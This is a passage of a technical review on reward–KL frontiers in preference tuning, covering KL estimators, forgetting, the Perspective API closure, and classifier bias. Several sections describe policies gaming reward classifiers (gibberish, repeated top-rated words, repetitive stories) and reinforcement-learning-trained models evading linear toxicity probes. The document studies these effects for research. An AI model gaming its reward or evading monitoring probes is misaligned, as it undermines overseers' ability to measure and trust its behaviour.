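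The plain estimator is accurate enough for a plot. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, its error is about 2% of the measured KL, which is probably much less than the difference between two training runs. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator roughly halves the variance, so it is about as accurate as the plain estimator with twice as many samples. The control variate estimator with a coefficient of 1 has an error of about 40% with one sample per prompt, and it was especially unstable on neutral and negative prompts.

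The estimator has high variance, and its average is too low by 0.48 nats. Amini and colleagues attributed the bias to numerical instability in computing π_ref(y)/π(y), and the variance to rare samples, often negative reviews that the reference model was likely to write and the policy was not.

Rare texts missing from the sample could also explain the low average. All the estimators used the same samples, so the 0.48-nat difference must come from the extra term, which means that π_ref(y)/π(y) averaged 0.52 instead of 1. The ratio would average about that if the policy's samples covered only half of the reference model's usual output. A policy that had almost stopped writing negative reviews would produce this result, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm that this happened.

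### Training with a less noisy penalty

Estimation error matters more during training, when each update uses far fewer texts. Amini and colleagues trained on batches of 32. If estimates from single texts have a standard deviation of 3.6 nats, the plain estimate for a batch has a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats. Updates also require the gradient of the KL divergence (how it changes with each of the model's parameters), so they derived a Rao–Blackwellised estimator for that as well.

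They compared the two gradient estimators using RLOO, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. Over five runs each, reward and KL varied widely with the plain estimator, while the new one reliably gave high reward at moderate KL. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, varying β from 0.01 to 0.1. The new estimator produced 76% of the points on the combined frontier, and 95% of those with KL below 5 nats. If the estimators made no difference, we would expect about half. Both results were statistically significant, but these shares do not measure how much the new estimator increased reward at a given KL.

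Both estimators have the same average, so the choice between them doesn't change the objective or its best policy. The difference between their frontiers comes from noise alone. This adds to the doubts about PPO's position below DPO on the 2023 plot, because only PPO uses a sampled estimate of KL in its training objective.

Switching PPO to the new estimator requires care because PPO often trains on texts from a slightly older version of the policy, and many libraries compute the log ratio with that older version's probabilities. Amini and colleagues showed that simply replacing those log ratios with exact next-token divergences gives a biased estimate, and they advised against it.

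### Why 6.76 nats and not 0.69

If half of the reference model's reviews are positive, a policy can write only positive ones at a KL of 0.69 nats, as the two-outcome example showed. The DPO policy's KL was 6.76 nats, almost ten times as high, which is as selective as keeping one text in 860. This suggests that much of the drift was unrelated to making reviews positive.

Two features of the experiment weaken that comparison. The first is that the training pairs, like the log odds in 2019, reward how positive a review is, not just whether it is positive. A policy that wrote only the highest-scoring 1 in 860 of the reference model's reviews would have a KL of 6.76 nats, even if it hadn't drifted in any way unrelated to the score. By that point, the average probability of a positive review would hardly rise, because it can't exceed 1.

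Negative prompts also raise the minimum KL divergence. If only 1% of the reference model's continuations of "A dreadful" are positive, a model that writes only positive ones has a KL divergence of at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If one prompt in five is like this and the rest are balanced, the average minimum is 1.5 nats. For the minimum to reach 6.76 nats, the reference model would have to continue the typical prompt positively only once in 860 tries, which is implausible for the openings of IMDB reviews.

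A more direct test would use the fact that, for each prompt, the total divergence splits exactly into two parts:

KL of texts = KL of scores + average KL among texts with the same score

The first part compares how often the two models produce texts with each score. The second part covers every other change, such as a switch to British spelling. This second part is zero for the best policy π*, because π* multiplies the probability of all texts with the same score by the same factor. Scoring the sampled texts from both models would give a rough estimate of the first part, and subtracting that estimate from 6.76 would give the drift unrelated to reward. Amini and colleagues did not report these scores, so the size of the second part is unknown.

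### Length, temperature and direction

Researchers can get very different KL values for the same two models depending on how they measure divergence. How much the total KL divergence rises with text length depends on how the policy differs from the reference model. If a policy keeps only the positive half of the reference model's reviews, the total never exceeds 0.69 nats, however long the reviews are. Using extra exclamation marks throughout, however, adds divergence in every sentence. Dividing the total by length doesn't make two experiments comparable, because most of the drift may occur in the first few words, which set the tone.

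The sampling temperature has a large effect too. In the three-word example, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one:

| How the measurement uses temperature | Result (nats) |
|---|---|
| Both models at 1 | 0.50 |
| Policy at 0.5, reference model at 1 | 0.92 |
| Both models at 0.5 | 1.46 |
| Words sampled from the policy at 0.5, but both probabilities computed at 1 | 0.82 |

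The first three rows correctly measure different quantities. The last is wrong because the samples come from one distribution and the policy's probabilities from another. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a per-token version of Schulman's estimator, a result computed on tokens from any distribution other than the policy's does not estimate KL in either direction. With the mismatched temperatures above, Schulman's formula gives 0.39 and the plain one gives 0.82. The two should agree up to sampling noise when the code is correct, so comparing them is a useful check.

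Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for both models in 2019, while Amini and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 during training. Their KL values would therefore be on different scales even if length and training were the same.

The direction of KL matters most when the policy has stopped producing something. In the example with "dull" at 0.1%, KL(π || π_ref) is 0.87 nats, while KL(π_ref || π) is 2.86. The names for the two directions are also confusing. Papers on drift often call KL(π_ref || π) "forward" and KL(π || π_ref) "reverse", while papers on training objectives use the same words but replace the reference model with the best policy π*.

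Zeng and colleagues linked DPO's loss of variety to its use of reverse KL, which tends to favour a few common kinds of output over full coverage. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used a simple simulation in *Retaining by Doing* to show that this tendency depends on the starting model. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two peaks and trained a policy towards the new peak. When the policy could form only one peak, minimising reverse KL lost 0.70 of the old peak on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.64 lost with forward KL. When the policy began with two peaks, minimising reverse KL left the old peak largely intact and moved only the other, while minimising forward KL lost 0.12 of the old peak.

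### Does KL predict forgetting?

A model trained on a new task often becomes worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argued that KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. If they are right, the horizontal axis of a reward-KL frontier would also indicate how much ability the model has lost on other tasks.

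In a 2025 study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO training rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, GRPO caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to recognise whether a digit was odd or even, then measured how much worse it became at clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies could score perfectly. They fitted a curve in each of several measures of change:

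| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL(starting model \|\| trained model) | 96% |
| KL(trained model \|\| starting model) | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 52–55% |
| Change in the network's weights | 34–58% |

The second row uses KL in the same direction as the film-review plots, and the fit is almost as good as in the first row. For the language models, KL in the first row's direction explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed this weaker fit to noise in the KL and accuracy estimates.

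They also worked out which correct labels for the digits would require the smallest KL divergence, and fine-tuned the network on those. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because they changed the target distribution deliberately and forgetting changed as predicted. But the network was very small, and they did not explain why a shift on the new task should damage old abilities.

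To explain reinforcement learning's advantage, they proved that, with a reward of 1 or 0, an idealised form of it ends at the perfect-scoring policy closest in KL to the starting model. For film reviews, that policy keeps only the positive half of the reference model's output, which gives the KL of 0.69 nats. The proof does not cover graded rewards like the log odds in the 2019 sentiment task, where training without a penalty produced gibberish.

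Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning forgets less, in tests on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. On an arithmetic puzzle, fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points and lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points, and the average on other tasks rose by 0.5.

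But they reported that the link between KL and forgetting "does not always hold" in their experiments. They attributed the advantage to training on the model's own current output. Fine-tuning on correct answers the model generated at the start of each round caused little or no forgetting, while fine-tuning only on answers from the original model caused a lot.

Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's KL penalty and found that forgetting hardly changed, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. This does not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, whose own GRPO runs had no penalty, because training on a model's own output can keep KL low without one. The two groups disagree about whether KL predicts forgetting in general. The evidence so far supports treating a high KL as a warning, but not using it to calculate how much ability a model has lost.

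Shenfeld and colleagues' results on the science questions also conflict with the 2023 film-review result. They tested SimPO, which trains on fixed preference pairs, as DPO does. At the same accuracy, SimPO moved the model further in KL than GRPO did and caused more forgetting. In the film-review test, DPO reached a given reward with less KL than PPO. The source of the data may explain the difference, because SimPO's incorrect answers came from an outside model, while DPO's film-review pairs came from the reference model.

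### Equal KL, different losses

Two policies at the same KL can differ in fluency and variety. Here the shifted policy from the three-word example is compared with another that writes "dull" almost every time. Perplexity is measured under the reference model. Variety is e raised to the entropy, which is the number of equally likely words that would have the same entropy.

| Policy | great | fine | dull | KL (nats) | Perplexity | Variety (words) |
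|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Repetitive | 2.0% | 2.9% | 95.1% | 0.50 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

For a single word, KL determines only the difference between log perplexity and entropy, so policies with the same KL can differ in both. The first policy uses words that are less likely under the reference model but keeps most of its variety, while the second uses a likely word and keeps hardly any variety.

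The same can happen at 6.76 nats. One policy could write only the warmest 1 in 860 of the reference model's reviews, all as readable as before. Another could write the reference model's ordinary reviews but end each with a meaningless phrase that the reference model adds to 1 review in 860. Both policies have a KL of exactly ln 860, or about 6.76 nats. The film-review frontiers from 2023 and 2024 plot only reward at each KL value, so if a classifier gave reviews with the meaningless phrase the same reward as the warm reviews, both policies would appear at the same point.

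## 2026: the closing of Perspective API and what classifier rewards leave out

The height of a point on a reward–KL plot depends on the classifier that scores the text. For toxicity, researchers have usually used Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit is closing on 31 December 2026. After that, many published toxicity scores will be impossible to check. The scores already had problems, because Jigsaw changed the underlying model without notice and people often disagreed with its ratings of detoxified text. Sentiment tests have a related weakness, since the same classifier often labels the training pairs and scores the result.

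### A scorer without version numbers

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. In 2021, the service was processing 500 million requests a day, according to a Jigsaw press release. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for closing the service, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

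*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data, and 50 to measure online discussions. Another 83 compared it with other classifiers, and the remaining 18 were critiques.

Jigsaw retrained the Perspective model without version numbers or a full list of changes, so users could not request an earlier version. The API also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its documentation. This hardly affects RealToxicityPrompts, where a 20-token continuation is about 100 characters long, but an insult in the third paragraph of a chatbot's answer might not affect the score. The training labels didn't match the published definition, which required a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Under the labelling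 instructions, annotators could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone.

The scores are easy to misread as well. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them on data in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that a score s is the exact probability of toxicity in such a set. Where toxic text is rarer, the odds that a text with that score is toxic are s/(1 − s) times the ratio of toxic to non-toxic texts:

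| Score | Half of texts toxic | 2.6% toxic | 0.1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 7.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 34% | 1.9% |

The 2.6% is the earlier rough estimate for GPT-2 on harmless prompts, and 0.1% might describe a well-detoxified model. The calculation assumes that toxic and harmless texts each keep their usual spread of scores, which training against the scorer would change. Still, it shows why false alarms make up a growing share of flagged texts as a model becomes less toxic.

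Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets before the closure. They released record identifiers and scores without the texts, so users must fetch those from the original sources, and some may no longer be available. Researchers can run a new scorer on the same snippets and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. They can't use the archive to score a new policy's continuations, because those didn't exist when the scores were collected.

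### Same text, different year

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much the retraining changed scores. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores dated from 2020 or before. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a net fall of 46%, though they reported it as 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228, and the number in the bottom quarter rose from 25,000 to 48,600.

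They also rescored the output of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for only about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A 1.7-point change moved it twelve places because many models' scores are very close, so the ranking was already sensitive to small changes.

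If a researcher tests a new method in 2023 but copies the baseline figures from a 2021 paper, the new method is scored by a more lenient version of Perspective and looks better even if its text is equally toxic. The effect can be as large as the gains that papers report. For a detoxification method called UDDIA, Pozzobon and colleagues found that rescoring the same outputs lowered expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. No single correction factor would fix this, because the shift differed between methods. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic after rescoring, and further training on non-toxic documents looked less toxic.

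Some of the toxicity results described earlier may have this problem. The Quark paper took its figures for older methods such as GeDi from previous papers, so a change in the scorer could account for part of Quark's lead over them. Its narrow lead over PPO is less likely to be affected, since the same researchers ran both methods. A more lenient scorer could also partly explain why the toxicity probability reported for the smallest GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 in 2020 to 0.234 in 2022.

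Even the division into toxic and non-toxic prompts depends on when the prompts were scored. Most papers score their own continuations but keep the published labels for the prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both prompts and continuations, measured toxicity went back up, especially on toxic prompts, presumably because only the worst prompts still counted as toxic.

They advised publishing every model's texts with the date of scoring, and rescoring old texts for each new comparison. After 2026 nobody can rescore texts with Perspective. Comparisons within one paper remain usable if the same version of the scorer was used for all the texts. Figures from separate papers are comparable only if the texts survive and someone rescores them all with another tool.

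### What detoxification removed

Even with a stable scorer, a lower score might not mean less toxic text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared Perspective with human raters on text from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. To make the model's output less toxic, they tried removing high-scoring documents from the training data, steering the model with PPLM, and resampling its output. For resampling, they generated up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.

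Resampling alone cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05, and all three methods together cut it to 0.01. Resampling can make no text more than four times as likely, so its KL divergence from the original model is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, a small fraction of the 18 nats that Faal and colleagues allowed PPO.

The raters confirmed that the text had become less toxic on average. But when the most strongly detoxified models produced continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters judged most of them non-toxic. The errors followed a pattern. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Training a model further against Perspective would partly teach it to avoid that word. The raters are also an imperfect standard, since their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance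 and 1 is perfect.

The strictest filter kept only 22% of the training documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as one with a third of its parameters. Filtering hurt prediction more for sentences about female actors than about male actors, and more for sentences about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans. It also hurt prediction more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what researchers call White-aligned English.

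*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern with GPT-2 medium. It measured perplexity on tweets that Perspective rated as non-toxic, which detoxification should not have made less likely. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. With GeDi, perplexity on African-American English rose from about three times to almost 400 times that on White-aligned English at the strongest setting.

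In a human comparison on 100 prompts, all the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English. Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labels. Crowdworkers often misjudge the dialect as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity.

Neither study used PPO or DPO, so the size of these effects in preference tuning is unknown. But the biased labels would affect any method that takes its reward from such a classifier. Xu and colleagues expected sentiment training to have the same effects, because sentiment datasets also have racial biases, but did not test this.

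This kind of harm would barely show on a reward–KL plot. If 2% of the reference model's texts mention some minority group, and the policy stops producing those texts but keeps the rest in the same proportions, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.98), or about 0.02 nats. Welbl and colleagues similarly warned that a filter can remove a whole topic while hardly changing the average prediction loss.

Perspective can also exaggerate differences between groups. When Welbl and colleagues prompted their original model with tweets, its toxicity probability was 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10, in samples of 100 each.

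Later work found that Perspective flagged some harmless text and missed some abuse. Studies surveyed by Hartmann and colleagues found that it flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech, but missed hatred expressed indirectly. Nogara and colleagues (2025) found that it rated German as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A policy could therefore get a good toxicity score by avoiding harmless words that Perspective flags while keeping veiled insults. Outsiders can measure these biases but can't trace their causes, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data.

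### The classifier as labeller and judge

In the 2023 film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used the sentiment classifier SiEBERT both to label the preference pairs and to score the finished policies, while standard PPO trained on a learned reward model. Whether the plot reveals a policy's tricks depends on which of the two models the policy exploits:

| What the policy writes | Learned reward model | SiEBERT | Position on the plot |
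|---|---|---|---|
| Empty phrases that only the learned model overrates | High | Low | Low |
| Empty phrases that SiEBERT overrates | High or low | High | High |
| Warm, readable reviews | High | High | High |

Exploiting the learned reward model produces a gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward, which SiEBERT supplies, but exploiting SiEBERT itself looks exactly like success. DPO's training pairs also contain SiEBERT's errors, so part of its lead over PPO could in principle come from learning those errors better, and this can't be ruled out from the plot. In the DiscoPOP experiments, Lu and colleagues called the same classifier a "proxy for ground truth", which is more accurate than "ground truth".

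The clearest case of a policy exploiting a sentiment classifier is still the gibberish produced in 2019 by training without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the best evidence is the 77% preference for the model trained on human feedback over the one trained on the classifier's scores. The papers on DPO and its successors plot reward against KL for film reviews but don't count repeated phrases or stock praise.

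A simpler scorer shows how the incentive to repeat arises. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) uses VADER, a list of words that people rated from −4 to +4, to reward positive film reviews. The reward is the sum of the ratings divided by five, so a word with the top rating adds 0.8 every time it appears. The researchers limited the total to between −10 and 10 because PPO training collapsed without a limit. Even with the limit, repeating a top-rated word keeps raising the reward until the 13th use. The collapse is only indirect evidence of exploitation, since very large rewards can also destabilise PPO.

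Story writing provides more direct evidence. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes a version of Qwen3-4B trained directly on a language model's assessments of its stories, and this training raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.5 to 13.6. Some stories also contained stray symbols, such as "__+#" in place of the length of time a reporter had covered small-town oddities. The paper's proposed method, which compares stories in pairs and trains in a planned order, had a repetition score of 7.5, lower than before training. Repetition is therefore a risk with this kind of reward, but better training can avoid it.

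### Do detectors survive being trained against?

Training on a detector's output may also ruin the detector. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. They had Gemma-3-1B, a base model with no alignment training, write five responses to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. A text classifier or a set of probes picked the least and most toxic responses to each comment, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs using DPO with β = 0.1.

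Afterwards, Wehner and Fritz tested probes that had not been used in training, and new ones that they trained on the finished model. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random toxic answer scores higher than a random non-toxic one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What chose the pairs | Toxic answers afterwards | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
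| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the answers were toxic. The probes that had chosen the pairs still worked after training, with AUCs of 0.977 and 0.987. Wehner and Fritz had worried that the model would learn to evade them, but probe accuracy fell most when the text classifier had chosen the pairs. They suggested that DPO on probe-labelled pairs encourages a model to keep the features the probes use to tell good answers from bad. They also concluded that retraining restores a probe's accuracy, but in the text-classifier run the retrained probes did worse than the held-out ones.

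The experiment can't show whether the text classifier itself still worked, because the same classifier chose the pairs, labelled the answers used to train the probes, and decided which answers counted as toxic at the end. The fall in AUC therefore has two possible explanations. The model may now represent toxicity in a way that the probes don't detect. Or many of the answers that the classifier still flags may be harmless, as Welbl and colleagues found after strong detoxification, in which case the probes are correct where they differ from the classifier. Human ratings of the flagged answers would show which explanation is right.

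Wehner and Fritz used one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% could easily be due to chance.

The training method matters too. In a second experiment, the model was fine-tuned on toxic comments with the probe's score added as a penalty. This reduced toxic answers only from 38% to 35%, and every kind of probe kept an AUC of at least 0.94. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning could learn to evade standard linear probes, although probes with other designs resisted evasion, so a detector that still works after DPO may fail after PPO.

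### Checking and replacing the scorer

The easiest check is to score the outputs with a second classifier that was not used in training. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) uses one sentiment classifier for the reward and another for the final results. *ZYN* (2023) takes its reward from a language model's answer to the question "Is this movie review positive?" and uses a separate classifier to score the reviews. If the training reward keeps rising with KL while the second classifier's score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the first classifier.

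This check fails when both classifiers make the same mistake. Two sentiment classifiers trained only on real reviews may both rate gibberish as positive. Toxicity classifiers often share training data. For example, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists one version of Detoxify and a RoBERTa classifier from the group s-nlp among its scorers. Both were trained on Civil Comments, a collection of labelled comments from Jigsaw.

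Detoxify and the s-nlp classifier also have different usual thresholds, 0.6 and 0.5, so switching scorers can change a toxicity rate even if both rank the texts identically. To address this, *"You" Is Not Toxic* also uses thresholds at which each classifier flags the same share of comments as the reference labels. To compare policies, researchers would have to set the threshold once on a fixed set of texts, because setting it separately on each policy's output would make every policy appear equally toxic.

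Human ratings avoid these shared errors, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes distressing for the raters. They are especially inefficient when toxicity is rare. To distinguish a policy with 1% toxic text from one with 0.5% at about 95% confidence, raters would need to read some 2,400 texts from each, even if they never made a mistake. Welbl and colleagues reduced the work by showing raters extra high-scoring texts and weighting the results to compensate. This works well for finding false alarms but gives less information about toxic texts with low scores. Film reviews need far fewer ratings because nearly every text has some tone, so a few hundred comparisons can reveal a moderate difference.

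An open classifier with a fixed version would end the problem of unannounced retraining. Hartmann and colleagues recommended open models with clear version numbers until someone builds a better instrument, but found none that was both reproducible and clear about what it measures. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits the notion of toxicity reflected in that data. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. Fixing the version makes such errors repeatable but doesn't reduce them, and if many researchers train against the same public classifier, the methods that look best may be the ones that suit its errors. OpenAI's free moderation service would bring back the retraining problem, because the model behind its name can change.

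Language-model judges can consider context and follow a written definition, which could help them distinguish an insult from a quotation of one. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models for screening content, take their definition of harmful text from the prompt. The prompt therefore affects the measurement, but researchers seldom keep track of its versions. In the 2023 experiment, a small change in the wording of the question reversed GPT-4's choice between DPO's and PPO's summaries. Hartmann and colleagues therefore asked researchers to disclose a judge's prompts and settings. The repetitive stories are a reason to use a different grader for the results when a judge also supplies the training reward.

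If researchers publish their policies' continuations along with the frontier, others can still, years later, rescore the texts with a new classifier, count repeated phrases or show the texts to raters. Rescoring would change each point's reward but not its KL value, which doesn't depend on the classifier.
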